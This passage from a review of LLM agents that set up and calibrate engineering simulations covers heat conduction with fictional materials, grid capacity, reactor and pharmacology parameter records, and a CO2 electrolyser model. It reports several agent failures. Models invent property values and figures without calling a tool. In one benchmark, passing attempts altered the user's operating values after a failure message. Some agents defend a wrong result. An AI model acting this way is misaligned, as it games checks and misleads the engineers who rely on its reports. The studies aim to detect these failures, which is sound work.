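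This model would mislead an engineer who wanted to save energy. The air leaves its heater at 113 °C instead of 126 °C, and the heater supplies 4.5 kW instead of 5.1 kW, which is 12 per cent too little. The supply air has a dew point of −9.4 °C instead of −14.8 °C, so it contains about 50 per cent more water vapour than in the reference. None of these errors makes the model fail level 4, because the dew point is within its wide band and the benchmark does not monitor the air between the heater and the wheel.

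Of the 372 trials that passed, 13 used operating values that differed from the description, and in 11 of these the passing attempt followed a level 4 message. Counting all 13 as failures lowers the overall pass rate from 66.4 to 64.1 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 produced nine of the 13, which amount to 18 per cent of its passes. Some of these changes may have been inadvertent, because without the description the language model could not check which numbers in its list the user had specified and which it had chosen itself.

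Calibration can go wrong in the same way if the optimiser is allowed to change both the heater's size and the temperature of its heating medium. An engineer should therefore hold the temperature at its measured value and fit only the size.

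## Heat conduction with invented material properties: what a verified database corrects

In the air-conditioning benchmark, the descriptions left the language model to choose most of the component sizes. Requests to simulate heat flow through a solid also often leave out information, in this case the material properties. An engineer writes "steel" and expects the software to supply the conductivity, density and specific heat. A language model can usually supply these values for steel, but those for a company's own alloy or a new composite were never in its training data, so it may make them up. Grounding means taking the values from a verified source instead.

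PDE-Agents, a system from 2026, sets up heat-conduction simulations from plain-language requests. Its developers tested it with and without a database of verified material properties. The agent fills in the geometry, material properties, boundary conditions and time steps for a fixed finite-element solver instead of writing simulation code. The developers had checked this solver against known solutions. Every run therefore uses the same conduction equation, and the developers could compare each material property with its true value.

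### Three materials that don't exist

Ten of the test tasks use fictional materials. Novidium is a composite of ceramic and metal, Cryonite is an insulating aerogel, and Pyrathane is a heat-resistant ceramic-metal that conducts heat nearly as well as copper. Their properties exist only in the database, so no language model could have memorised them.

The developers score the agent's choice of conductivity $k$, density $\rho$ and specific heat $c_p$ by a measure they call material property fidelity:

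$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p\,\in\,\{k,\,\rho,\,c_p\}} \frac{\left|p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{true}}\right|}{p_{\text{true}}}$$

Three correct values give a fidelity of 1. As written, the formula can go far below zero, but the published scores match it only if errors above 100 per cent are counted as 100 per cent. A specific heat of twice the true value then lowers the fidelity as much as one of ten times the true value.

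With the better of two retrieval designs, the agent used the exact values and reached a fidelity of 1.00. Without the database it reached 0.34, and its values changed from run to run:

| Material | Property | True value | Invented values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novidium | Conductivity, W/(m·K) | 73 | 10–50 |
| | Density, kg/m³ | 5420 | 3500–8960 |
| | Specific heat, J/(kg·K) | 612 | 130–900 |
| Cryonite | Conductivity, W/(m·K) | 0.42 | 0.15–35 |
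| | Density, kg/m³ | 1180 | 960–8940 |
| | Specific heat, J/(kg·K) | 1940 | 385–1370 |
| Pyrathane | Conductivity, W/(m·K) | 312 | 0.15–0.35 |
| | Density, kg/m³ | 3850 | 1600–1850 |
| | Specific heat, J/(kg·K) | 278 | 900–1470 |

All ten simulations with invented values ran to the end and counted as successes, so a success rate doesn't reveal this kind of error.

The invented numbers look like properties of real materials. Those for Pyrathane are typical of plastics, perhaps because the name resembles polyurethane, and 8960 kg/m³ is the density of copper. Running the task several times and looking for disagreement would expose the guesses for Cryonite, whose conductivity varied by a factor of more than 200. The same check would be much less likely to expose those for Pyrathane, because its invented conductivities were all roughly a thousand times too low and differed from one another by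 little more than a factor of two.

### From wrong properties to wrong temperatures

The developers then ran seven of the tasks twice, once with the true properties and once with invented ones. In three tasks the temperatures agreed to within 0.1 K, although one of them used a conductivity for Pyrathane that was almost 100 per cent too low. These three were steady simulations with fixed temperatures at the edges, where the conductivity drops out of the equation, as it did for the steel rod in the MOOSE study. The other four tasks involved changes over time or heat exchange with the surroundings:

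| Material | Error in $k$, % | Error in $\rho$, % | Error in $c_p$, % | Error in mean temperature, K | Error in highest or lowest temperature, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novidium | 38 | 65 | 78 | 20.7 | under 0.1 |
| Novidium | 86 | 45 | 18 | 1.3 | 46.6 |
| Cryonite | 138 | 659 | 77 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| Pyrathane | 100 | 58 | 188 | 363 | 949 |

The size of a property error doesn't reliably predict the size of the temperature error. Cryonite's density was more than seven times too high, but the mean temperature was off by only 0.3 K.

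A simulation can also get the temperatures right and the heat flow wrong. Heat flow is proportional to conductivity even where the temperature field doesn't depend on it. A Pyrathane plate 10 centimetres thick, with one side 100 K warmer than the other, passes 312 kilowatts per square metre. With an invented conductivity of 0.15 W/(m·K), the simulated plate has the same temperatures but passes only 150 watts per square metre. The comparison covers only temperatures, so it would miss this error.

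In the last row of the table, the highest temperature was 2949 K instead of 2000 K. How fast heat spreads depends on the diffusivity, $k/(\rho c_p)$, and the invented properties made it about 2,500 times too low. Heat that should cross 10 centimetres in about half a minute would take about a day. The developers attribute the overshoot to numerical instability, because the solver's settings did not suit such slow diffusion. A solid without a heat source cannot get hotter than its highest starting or surface temperature. Software can check this physical invariant without knowing the true conductivity.

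A looser check on whether temperatures were plausible detected few of the errors. The developers also calculate a physics score, the average of the fidelity and a test of whether the highest and lowest temperatures lie in an expected range. Without the database, the fictional materials had a physics score of 0.59 and a fidelity of 0.34, so their average on the temperature test must have been 0.84. A simulation can pass this test with badly wrong properties because boundary conditions often determine the highest and lowest temperatures.

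Fitting to measurements would correct some of these errors and hide others, as it did for the cooling body with the wrong heat capacity. Suppose an engineer records how a piece of Pyrathane warms up between surfaces at known temperatures and fits the conductivity. The recording determines only the diffusivity, which is the conductivity divided by the product of density and specific heat. With an invented density of 1600 kg/m³ and specific heat of 900 J/(kg·K), that product is 35 per cent too high, so the fit returns a conductivity of 420 W/(m·K) instead of the correct 312, which it returns with the database values. The predicted heat flow is then also 35 per cent too high.

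### Three designs on fifty tasks

Of the 50 tasks in the full comparison, ten use fictional materials, 12 state the properties explicitly, 15 name a common material, and 13 are ambiguous or computationally demanding. The developers froze the database during the test so that no run could add information that helped a later one.

In the first design, the agent has no access to the database. In the second, the instructions require it to check for warnings and query the database before every simulation. In the third, software searches the database for the three most similar successful runs and puts their settings into the prompt. The agent queries the database itself only if it doesn't know a material or a simulation fails.

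| | No database | Mandatory lookups | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, % | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Fidelity, failed runs counted as 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Fidelity, completed runs only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Fidelity, fictional materials, completed runs only | 0.34 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Mean time, seconds | 12.9 | 60.8 | 28.7 |

Mandatory lookups caused all three failures. In two tasks, the agent used up its 25 steps on repeated queries and never started the simulation. In the third, which involved Pyrathane, the queries and a numerically difficult problem together took longer than the 420-second limit. With examples in the prompt, the agent completed this task in 170 seconds and five steps. When warned about a possible problem with the time step, the agent sometimes reported the warning and stopped instead of changing the step.

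The difference between 94 and 100 per cent could be due to chance. The difference in fidelity is more informative. On the 40 tasks without fictional materials, the published averages imply a fidelity of 0.91 without the database and also 0.91 with examples in the prompt, so the whole advantage of the better design came from the ten fictional materials. For completed runs with mandatory lookups, the figure for ordinary tasks is only about 0.78, so requiring the model to use a correct database was associated with worse property values than giving it no database.

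An earlier test on seven tasks with fictional materials supports the same conclusion. With the language model Qwen3-Coder-Next, fidelity was 0.40 without the database, 0.14 with mandatory lookups and 1.00 with examples in the prompt. The correct values were available in both designs that used the database, but they reliably ended up in the simulation only when software had added them to the prompt before the model started work.

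The developers also tried the simplest method, writing the true properties into the task description. This also gave a fidelity of 1.00 and was the fastest method, at 11.7 seconds per task. An engineer who knows the values can therefore just state them. A database is useful when the engineer doesn't know which materials a task will need, or when there are too many to enter by hand.

The better design is less dependable than its perfect completion rate suggests. In a separate test, the agent started with material data but no stored runs, worked through the 50 tasks twice, and completed 88 of the 100 runs. On the hard tasks it completed both times, fidelity rose from 0.78 in the first pass to 0.87 in the second, when it could use earlier runs as examples.

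Requiring a language model to read reference material can also help. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 110 OpenFOAM fluid-flow tasks and compared the computed fields with reference solutions. It solved 80.9 per cent of the tasks without tutorials, 92.7 per cent when it could open them, and 96.4 per cent when it had to read the relevant one first. Shi and Zhang conclude that it matters whether the right material reaches the language model, not how it gets there. This is compatible with the PDE-Agents result, because reading one tutorial before starting takes little work, whereas the agent in PDE-Agents had to repeat its queries before every attempt and had a limited number of steps.

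### When the database is biased

A database can only make a simulation as accurate as its entries. Lee, Ely and colleagues (2025), in *AGAPI-Agents*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model that they connected to materials databases and physics software. They first asked it for properties of 30 materials that are not in the database, such as fictional catalogue numbers and chemically implausible compounds. The model invented values for eight of the materials without the tools and for one with the tools. Lee and colleagues call this a ninefold reduction because they calculated it from rounded percentages. Another 12 answers with the tools, and nine without, gave neither a clear number nor a clear refusal.

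They then compared answers about real materials with experiments. Access to the database reduced the average error by 27 per cent for stiffness under pressure and by 46 per cent for the dielectric constant, which describes how a material responds to an electric field. But it increased the error by 40 per cent for the band gap, the energy an electron needs to carry current, and more than fivefold for the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting.

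The agent copied the database's band gap exactly for all 53 materials that had one, so the errors in those values came from the database. It holds results of quantum-mechanical calculations, which tend to underestimate band gaps, while the language model had often memorised measured values for well-known materials. The error also depends heavily on which calculation the agent retrieves. Three methods in the same database had average errors of 1.42, 0.48 and 0.27 electronvolts, though the most accurate one covered only six of the materials.

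Without tools, the language model relied on memory and was inaccurate for unfamiliar materials. Its average error was 1.86 electronvolts for 57 crystals with defects and 1.25 electronvolts for 60 hypothetical compounds, because it mostly gave a value close to the textbook figure for the original crystal. The errors with tools were nearly zero, but they are weak evidence of accuracy because the same software supplied both the answers and the reference values.

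It is better to use measured values where they exist and to treat calculated ones as uncertain. In calibration, a biased value can do as much harm as an invented one with the same error.

The agent also did not reliably correct its users, even with access to the database. Lee and colleagues wrote 20 prompts that each contained a deliberate mistake, such as a band gap of 5 electronvolts for silicon, and the agent pointed out the mistake in only 10.

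### When the agent doesn't use its tool

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that assesses whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to an electricity grid. One of its tools finds the largest load a given point in the network can take. The tool simulates the network at the middle of a range of loads, keeps the half that contains the limit, and repeats until the range is narrower than 1 megawatt.

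During development, someone asked the agent for the maximum load at one point of a standard test network with 118 nodes. Its language model, DeepSeek-R1, answered "approximately 127 MW" without calling the simulation tool. The tool, which had no faults in its simulation or data, gave 3.9 MW, so the model's answer was about 33 times too high.

Shamseldein added three safeguards. The instructions now forbid specific figures that don't come from a simulation. Ordinary software detects questions about maximum capacity and runs the tool directly, without leaving the decision to the language model. A text search adds a warning if the answer contains numbers with units but the agent did not call a suitable tool.

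The language model can bypass every safeguard except direct routing, which covers only questions about capacity. The text search checks whether a suitable tool ran, but not whether each number came from it, so an agent could run one simulation, invent a second figure and receive no warning. It is also unclear how much the safeguards help in practice. When Shamseldein switched off the routing and the text search, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 still called the tool for all eight capacity questions, so the original failure did not recur.

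A stricter check would compare every property in a generated simulation's final input file with its source entry in the database. This is easy with PDE-Agents because its solver takes the properties as separate inputs. In free-form code, the same number may appear in several places or only multiplied by other values.

### Records of where each parameter came from

A record of sources lets an engineer check values that no central database contains. Joo and colleagues compiled one by hand for their desiccant plant. In *AutoSAM*, Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues (2026) have an agent compile one for models of nuclear reactors. The agent reads reports, drawings and spreadsheets and writes the parameters, with their sources, into an intermediate file. It also lists missing data and labels any value it has assumed. An engineer can correct this file before the agent turns it into input for SAM, a program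 that calculates flow and temperature in reactor cooling systems.

The labels matter because the agent has instructions to fill gaps so that the simulation can run. In two test cases based on real reactor designs, it found 45 of 51 required items in PDF documents and all 37 geometric details in drawings. The simulations still ran despite the six missing items, so an engineer without a list of gaps would have no sign that some inputs were assumptions, not design data.

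Abulawi and colleagues checked the results against expected behaviour, for example that the coolant warms in the core and cools in the heat exchanger. They did not compare the results with models built by experts. A wrong flow resistance or heat capacity could pass such a check, because it changes the size of the temperature rise but not its direction.

*Structured Schemas for Provenance-Rich, LLM-Assisted QSP Model Calibration* (Eliason and Popel, 2026) presents a stricter system for pharmacology, where models of disease and drug action need parameters from many published experiments. The language model has to record each number with its unit, a citation and a quotation that contains the number. Software then checks that the number appears in the quotation, that the cited paper exists under that title, that the units are valid and that the accompanying code runs.

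Eliason and Popel used it for a model of pancreatic cancer. None of the 18 extractions with detailed logs passed at the first attempt, and the language model needed 50 retries in total. Unit errors were the most common problem, and four of the 24 recorded types of error were invented citations. The automatic checks can miss an invented number if the language model also invents a quotation that contains it. A separate program searches the cited paper for the quotation, but Eliason and Popel ran it only on selected records because the full text is not always available.

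The records also show how well each source fits its purpose. Fewer than half of the 37 records for individual parameters came from experiments on pancreatic cancer, and 35 per cent came from mice. A value from another species must have an uncertainty of at least a factor of two, so that the later fit can adjust it. Engineers face the same problem when the only available conductivity is for a similar alloy or a different temperature. Such a record shows which parameters a fit should hold fixed, which it may adjust, and by how much.

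The records that passed the checks were still not ready to use. Human modellers changed the extracted numbers in 46 per cent of the 37 records, the type of equation connecting the measurement to the parameter in 65 per cent, and the assessment of the source in all of them. A quotation can prove that a paper reports a certain growth rate, but not that the growth in that experiment was exponential.

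### A correct value in the wrong equation

*ThermoQA* (Düzkar, 2026) tests knowledge of properties separately from the ability to use them. Its 293 thermodynamics problems range from looking up the properties of steam to calculating the efficiency of a power plant. The three best language models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the lookups correctly. They did worse where textbooks offer few values to memorise. For water above its critical point, where properties change steeply with temperature, all six models scored between 45 and 90 per cent. One model gave an enthalpy of 1,887 kilojoules per kilogram instead of 2,586.

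In a preliminary experiment, Düzkar gave the models access to CoolProp, a library of verified fluid properties. Scores on lookups rose to nearly 100 per cent for every model, while scores on complete cycles hardly changed. The remaining errors were in the models' methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, repeatedly used formulas for constant specific heat in problems that specified that it varies with temperature.

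Several models also reversed the formula for a compressor. With $h_1$ for the enthalpy at the inlet, $h_{2s}$ for the outlet enthalpy of an ideal compressor, and $\eta$ for the efficiency, the work per kilogram is

$$w = \frac{h_{2s} - h_1}{\eta}$$

The models multiplied the ideal work by the efficiency, which is correct for a turbine, but a compressor's ideal work should be divided by it. If an ideal compressor needs 40 kilojoules per kilogram and the real one has an efficiency of 0.8, the true work is 50 kilojoules per kilogram, but the models' formula gives 32. This error can occur even when both enthalpies come from a verified library.

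Fitting would expose this error, because the reversed formula needs an impossible efficiency of 1.25 to reproduce the measured 50 kilojoules. If the engineer also fitted the enthalpies, the formula could match the measurement with a believable efficiency. Holding verified values fixed therefore has a second benefit, which is that fewer parameters can change to compensate for a wrong equation. Data-sheet values can expose a wrong motor model in the same way.

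A correct property value can still produce a wrong result if the equation assumes a different convention. Enthalpy has no natural zero, and tables for the refrigerant R-134a use different zero points. One common convention sets the enthalpy of the liquid at 0 °C to 200 kilojoules per kilogram, and another gives about 52 for the same state. The difference cancels if both enthalpies in the compressor formula come from the same table, but mixing the tables adds an error of almost 150 kilojoules per kilogram. A useful property record therefore includes the reference state as well as the value, unit and source.

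A verified value has no effect if the simulation's equation doesn't use it. The MOOSE file without a time derivative solves an equation that doesn't include density or specific heat, so an agent could take both from a perfect database, reach a fidelity of 1.00, and still get the warming of the steel rod wrong.

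## A carbon dioxide electrolyser: near-agreement with commercial software when experts supply the equations

An expert can guard against missing terms by supplying the equations as well as the material properties. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) did this for part of a carbon dioxide electrolyser, which uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. They wrote a guide containing every equation, parameter and numerical method, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude models turned it into a program in Julia, an open-source programming language. The simulated currents were within about 2 per cent of those from an equivalent model in COMSOL, a commercial simulation package.

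### Why the equations are hard to solve

The model covers only the cathode, the electrode where carbon dioxide reacts. The gas passes through a dry porous layer into a thin catalyst layer, which contains silver particles and liquid. It dissolves there, and two reactions share the current:

$$\mathrm{CO_2 + H_2O + 2e^- \rightarrow CO + 2OH^-}$$

$$\mathrm{2H_2O + 2e^- \rightarrow H_2 + 2OH^-}$$

Both reactions produce hydroxide (OH⁻), which combines with dissolved carbon dioxide to form bicarbonate and carbonate. A higher current produces more hydroxide, which uses up more carbon dioxide and slows the production of carbon monoxide.

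Each quantity affects the others, so the program has to solve all the equations together. The equations are also stiff, meaning that they combine very fast and very slow processes. Here, hydroxide and carbon dioxide react orders of magnitude faster than they diffuse through the electrode. The program uses Newton's method, which improves an initial guess step by step and can fail if that guess is poor.

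Experts need elaborate procedures to solve such equations even with commercial software. *Membrane-Electrode Assemblies for Electrochemical Reduction of CO2 to Ethylene* (2025) describes a COMSOL model that solves first for gas flow, then for gas composition, electric charge, water and temperature, and finally for all of them together. It raises the voltage from 1.9 to 4 volts in about 2,100 steps of 1 millivolt. Where concentrations change sharply, its mesh cells are only 0.1 nanometres wide.

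Castro and colleagues kept their own model simpler. It is one-dimensional, so conditions vary only through the thickness of the electrode, and it assumes a steady state, a temperature of 50 °C and a fixed amount of liquid in the pores.

### A guide with five stages

The guide is a text file with 18 sections. It writes out each equation in full, because a name such as "standard Nernst–Planck" would leave the agent to fill in the details. It also lists the value, unit and source of every constant, sets the sign conventions and describes likely failures. The agent builds the model in five stages:

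| Stage | What it adds | Effect on the simulated carbon monoxide current |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diffusion in the liquid, the hydroxide and carbonate chemistry, and the reactions at the silver, with fixed concentrations at the boundary | Starting point |
| 2 | A limited exchange with the surrounding liquid, so that carbon dioxide can run low | Falls |
| 3 | Gas transport through the pores, and gas dissolving in the liquid | Rises |
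| 4 | Gas flow driven by pressure differences | Changes slightly |
| 5 | The electric field and the movement of ions in it | Rises |

The current rises in stage 5 because the field carries hydroxide and other negative ions away from the cathode, so more carbon dioxide stays dissolved. The number of unknowns grows from 400 in stage 1 to 1,480 in stage 5, so an error in the carbonate chemistry is much easier to find at the start. After each stage, the agent checks the results against limits in the guide, such as those on conservation of mass and charge, and draws plots. In the supervised builds, it then waits for a person to approve them.

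The agents didn't follow the guide completely. An earlier version of the guide required hand-derived formulas for the derivatives in Newton's method and a particular equation solver. Unless someone insisted on these, the agents used automatic differentiation and a solver that comes with Julia, and recorded why. The results were the same and the program was at least as fast, so Castro and colleagues adopted both changes. But they warn that agents often take a simpler route they consider equivalent, and that a person has to check for this.

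### Agreement with COMSOL

Castro and colleagues compared three supervised builds made by Claude Opus 5 with a COMSOL model that used the same equations and parameters. Across 44 voltages, the current that produces carbon monoxide differed from COMSOL's by an average (root mean square) of 2.27 milliamperes per square centimetre, or 0.7 per cent of the peak of about 330. The Julia results were consistently higher, by about 0.9 per cent at the peak and up to 2.2 per cent elsewhere, excluding currents below 5 milliamperes per square centimetre. The hydrogen current differed by an average of 1.07 milliamperes per square centimetre.

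The three builds differed from one another by 0.12 milliamperes per square centimetre, or about 0.04 per cent of the peak. The gap between the builds and COMSOL is about 19 times as large and always in the same direction, so it probably comes from something the builds share rather than from separate mistakes by the agents. Castro and colleagues suggest that slight differences in the mesh or the numerical methods cause it.

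They then had three agents with Opus 5 and three with Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, work through all five stages without human approval. All six builds produced virtually the same curves. With earlier versions of the guide, weaker Sonnet models had made more errors than Opus, and correcting those errors took more time than the models saved. Much of the improvement may come from the guide, though Sonnet 5 is also a newer model.

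These results are strong evidence that the agents correctly implemented the equations in the guide, but weaker evidence of how well the method would work for a new device. Castro and colleagues had used the COMSOL model to find and correct silent errors in the guide. Without such a reference, some of those errors might have remained, and all the builds could still have agreed with one another.

Agreement with COMSOL also can't show that the equations describe the real electrode. Both models treat the porous gas layer as dry, for example. If liquid partly flooded it in the real device, both would be wrong in the same way.

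### Fitting the reaction rates

The parameters of the reactions at the silver surface depend on the catalyst, so the agents fitted them to measurements published by Romiluyi, Danilovic and colleagues (2023) in *Membrane-electrode assembly design parameters for optimal CO2 reduction*. Romiluyi and colleagues had raised a cell's voltage in steps of 0.4 volts, held each step for at least 30 minutes and averaged the current over the last 15.

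Two parameters describe the carbon monoxide reaction. The exchange current density $i_0$ scales its rate at every voltage. The reorganisation energy $\lambda$ is the energy needed to rearrange the molecules before an electron can transfer, and it affects how quickly the rate rises with voltage. The fit also estimates parameters for the hydrogen reaction.

The agents used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no derivatives. With two parameters, it starts from three pairs of values, which form a triangle, and calculates the error for each pair. It then replaces the worst pair, usually with one on the opposite side of the triangle, and repeats this until the triangle has shrunk to almost a point. All the builds started from the same values and reached nearly the same result:

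| Builds | Number | $i_0$, A/m² | $\lambda$, eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Opus 5 | 3 | 106.47 ± 0.11 | 1.6111 ± 0.0004 |
| Autonomous, Opus 5 | 3 | 106.56 ± 0.07 | 1.6113 ± 0.0002 |
| Autonomous, Sonnet 5 | 3 | 106.51 ± 0.01 | 1.6108 ± 0.0003 |
| Autonomous, without project memory | 1 | 106.59 | 1.6109 |

The first nine builds were not fully independent. The agents had a project memory with notes from earlier work, including a value of about 106.5 for $i_0$ and a peak current of about 334 milliamperes per square centimetre. The guide also stated expected results for each stage, about twenty of which came from the first of the nine builds. The memory probably made little difference, because $\lambda$ agreed just as well even though the memory contained no value for it, and the build without the memory gave almost the same parameters.

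The small spread shows only that nearly identical programs agree when fitted to the same data. The catalyst's true properties may differ from the fitted values by more than 0.1 per cent. In *Coupling covariance matrix adaptation with continuum modeling for determination of kinetic parameters*, Corpus, Bui and colleagues (2023) fitted a reaction and transport model to 18 data sets for silver and obtained a broad range of values, probably because laboratories prepare the catalyst differently.

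### How well does the model match the measurements?

Castro and colleagues report that the fit brings the simulated current down to the measured values. They measure the match only by the sum of squared errors, which was 0.05608 in all three supervised builds. Without the number of points and the weighting, a reader can't convert this into a typical error in the current. They also don't compare it with the scatter between repeated measurements, so it is unclear how close the model's error is to the measurement noise. The model was fitted to these same measurements, so the match is not an independent test.

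The comparison also depends on an estimate of the voltage at the cathode. Romiluyi and colleagues plot their currents against the voltage of the whole cell, which includes losses in the anode and the membrane. The model contains neither, and its voltages refer to the cathode alone.

Another problem is that the agents fit the parameters at stage 4, before the model includes the movement of ions in the electric field. Stage 5 keeps the fitted values but raises the carbon monoxide current, which shifts the curve away from the one fitted to the data, so the figure of 0.05608 doesn't describe the final model. The fitted values may also be partly wrong, because they compensated for the missing ion movement, much as the heat-loss coefficient of the cooling body compensated for a missing term.

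Castro and colleagues chose stage 4 because its equations are easier to solve reliably. Fitting again at stage 5, starting from the stage 4 values, would remove the mismatch in the procedure. On a 32-core workstation, the final program took about 13 seconds for each run of 89 voltages, even on a finer mesh with 20,000 unknowns, so 300 runs should take about an hour. The mismatch doesn't affect the comparison with COMSOL, because both models used the same parameter values.

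### Errors in the guide

Mistakes in early versions of the guide show what happens when the expert's specification is wrong or unclear. One version didn't specify the sign convention for the flow of carbon dioxide at the boundary. In five of six early builds, the agent chose the wrong sign, so carbon dioxide left the electrode when it should have entered. The solver failed each time, which prompted a search for the cause. Some agents found it themselves and others needed a hint.

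Another version contained two conflicting formulas for diffusion in the liquid. Diffusion is slower in a porous material because the liquid fills only part of the space and the paths wind around the solid. A common correction multiplies the diffusivity by $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of the volume that the liquid fills. Only one formula included such a correction, and the results differed by a factor of 3.54. Both versions ran, and no agent mentioned the conflict. It was discovered when a person noticed that two builds gave different currents and told an agent to compare them.

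Castro and colleagues then tested this systematically by planting one error in each of four copies of a nearly finished guide. Four agents with Claude Opus 4.8 each built a model from one copy without knowing that it contained an error. A fifth agent used the correct guide. An error counted as detected only if, in its log, the agent identified it as a fault, named the affected equation and proposed a correction.

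| Planted error | Effect on the simulation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign in a boundary condition | The solver failed | The agent corrected it without help |
| Missing term in a conservation law | The equations no longer had a unique solution | The agent corrected it after a hint |
| Missing correction for diffusion in a porous material | The simulation ran and looked plausible | The agent never detected it |
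| Wrong units in an empirical formula | Transport coefficients were 30 times too high | The agent corrected it without help |

The agent corrected the wrong sign and the wrong units without help, and in both cases another passage in the guide contradicted the error. The missing term had a more obvious effect, but no other passage pointed to the cause. Castro and colleagues conclude that detection depended more on contradictions in the guide than on how severe the symptoms were. This is plausible, but each error was tested in only one build, which is too few to estimate how often an agent would find it.

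The altered guide omitted the diffusion correction throughout, including in its examples and expected values. The simulation converged at every stage and conserved electric charge almost exactly. One check gave a suspicious result, a voltage drop at the lower edge of the expected range. The agent attributed it to the liquid's high conductivity, which the error had caused. The human reviewer approved each stage from the plots, without reading the code.

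### How the fit absorbed the missing correction

The model without the diffusion correction still reproduced the measured currents, but its exchange current density was 41 per cent lower than in every other build. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the current depends on how easily carbon dioxide reaches the silver, $d$, and how fast it reacts there, $k$, which is proportional to $i_0$:

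$$i \propto \frac{1}{1/k + 1/d}$$

If $k$ and $d$ are both 1, the denominator is 2. With a diffusivity 3.54 times too high, $1/d$ falls to 0.28, so $1/k$ must rise to 1.72 to keep the current the same. The fit therefore lowers $k$, and with it $i_0$, by 42 per cent. The close match with the reported 41 per cent is partly luck, because the real electrode has more processes and their balance changes with voltage.

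In this simplified model, the error would show at other voltages. At a voltage low enough to make the reaction ten times slower, the faulty model's current would be 37 per cent too low. In the actual fit, the optimiser could also adjust $\lambda$, which changes how the reaction rate depends on voltage, and this could hide part of the mismatch.

An engineer would be unlikely to recognise the fitted value as wrong. The exchange current density of silver electrodes varies greatly with surface roughness, so handbooks can't give a standard value as they do for the conductivity of steel. Checking the diffusion formula against an independent source is more promising. Castro and colleagues also recommend comparing the model with an independent implementation, a case with an exact solution, or measurements that the fit didn't use.

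Simulations by Corpus and colleagues suggest a suitable measurement. The simulated electrodes had identical reaction rates but differed in the thickness of the liquid layer through which carbon dioxide diffuses. A conventional analysis gave different reaction parameters for each thickness, and these approached the true values as the layer became thinner. An engineer could therefore determine $i_0$ under conditions where diffusion hardly matters and then hold it fixed. A wrong diffusivity would then leave a systematic residual in the fit to the other measurements.

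### Implementing physics and choosing it

The agents in the electrolyser study implemented physics specified by an expert very accurately, but the study didn't test whether they could choose the right physics from a loose description. They never had to decide, for example, whether the carbonate chemistry matters or whether the electrode needs a separate equation for gas pressure. Castro and colleagues consider this much guidance necessary for now, because language models tend to take unphysical shortcuts or invent parameters. Agents that model motors and drive trains often have to choose the model structure themselves.

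The graphene study by Chiang and He gives some idea of what happens with less guidance. The researcher who worked with the assistants had no experience with MOOSE or this manufacturing process. Neither GPT nor Claude produced a simulation that converged when asked for the whole simulation in a single prompt. Building it in six stages worked, but the last stage, which adds the reaction at the copper surface, took 23 prompts with GPT and 11 with Claude. With four rules from the literature, such as the exact form of the transport equation, that stage took two prompts with GPT and four with Claude. The rules worked better as explicit requirements than as background information.

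The four rules still left important choices open. GPT based the growth rate on gas pressure, with an activation energy of 68.7 kilojoules per mole, while Claude based it on concentration, with an activation energy of 154 kilojoules per mole. The activation energy determines how strongly the reaction rate depends on temperature. In a furnace 100 K cooler than the simulated 1273 K, the rate constant for growth would fall by 43 per cent in GPT's model and by 71 per cent in Claude's. Both models conserve mass almost exactly, so a conservation check can't show which is better. Chiang and He did not calibrate either model against measured growth rates.

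Even with the rules, Claude at first left out the factor that slows growth as graphene covers the copper. A later version included it but calculated the gas density incorrectly, so the copper was almost completely covered within half a second, about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it with increasingly detailed physical arguments. A manual check eventually revealed the error. To catch such errors sooner, Chiang and He recommend using published reaction rates to make an independent estimate of the growth time and comparing it with the simulation. This is a single case with one researcher, so the prompt counts could differ a lot for someone else.

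Expert instructions can also matter for fitting. *Teaching an LLM agent to fit XRR curves with X-Ray Calc 3* (2026) describes an agent that fits X-ray reflection curves to find the thickness and roughness of thin films. Before the agent had a written procedure, three rounds of fits failed review with the same five kinds of defect. In one fit, a cobalt layer 17.1 ångströms thick had a roughness of 9.2 ångströms, more than half its thickness. No fit was accepted until the agent had a written procedure and had passed a test against expert fits it had not seen.

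## Motors, sleds and drive trains: agents that build a model and fit it themselves

The agents in the electrolyser study received every equation from experts, but Frochte and Schmidt gave theirs only a short description of a device, noisy measurements and the size of the noise. The agents had to choose the components, connect them in Modelica, fit the parameters and decide when the model was good enough. One of the five devices is a real magnet. The other four are simulations, so Frochte and Schmidt could compare the fitted values with the true ones.

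### Four devices and what their descriptions leave out

Frochte and Schmidt built a reference model of each simulated device, ran experiments on it and added random noise to the results. Each task leaves the agent a question that only the measurements can answer:

| Task | What the agent has to find in the data | Experiments for fitting | Experiment for validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mass on a spring | A damper, which the description doesn't mention | 5 N for half a second; constant 2 N | 3 N sine wave at 0.3 Hz |
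| 2. Sled on a spring | Friction, which the description doesn't mention | 8 N for half a second; constant 0.5 N; constant 3 N | 4 N sine wave at 0.25 Hz |
| 3. DC motor with flywheel | How far the data determine the coil's inductance | Voltage steps of 12 V and 6 V; 8 V sine wave at 0.2 Hz | 10 V sine wave at 1 Hz |
| 4. Battery-driven drive train | Why the speed slowly falls during long runs | Constant, stepped and slowly varying brake torque | A different series of torque steps |

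There is clear evidence of the missing parts. In task 1, the oscillation dies away after the force stops, so something must absorb energy. In task 2, a constant force of 0.5 N doesn't move the sled. Without friction, the sled would swing back and forth around a point 10 centimetres further along, a distance 50 times the measurement noise. In task 4, according to the description, the speed recovers after someone services the battery pack. The agent has to work out that the battery's voltage falls as it discharges, an effect that shows only in the half-hour experiment.

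The inductance in task 3 has almost no visible effect on the measurements. It delays the current by about half a millisecond, but the samples are 50 milliseconds apart, so the current has long settled by the next one. Frochte and Schmidt chose the value for this reason. A good agent should report that the data hardly determine the inductance.

### From the description to a calibrated file

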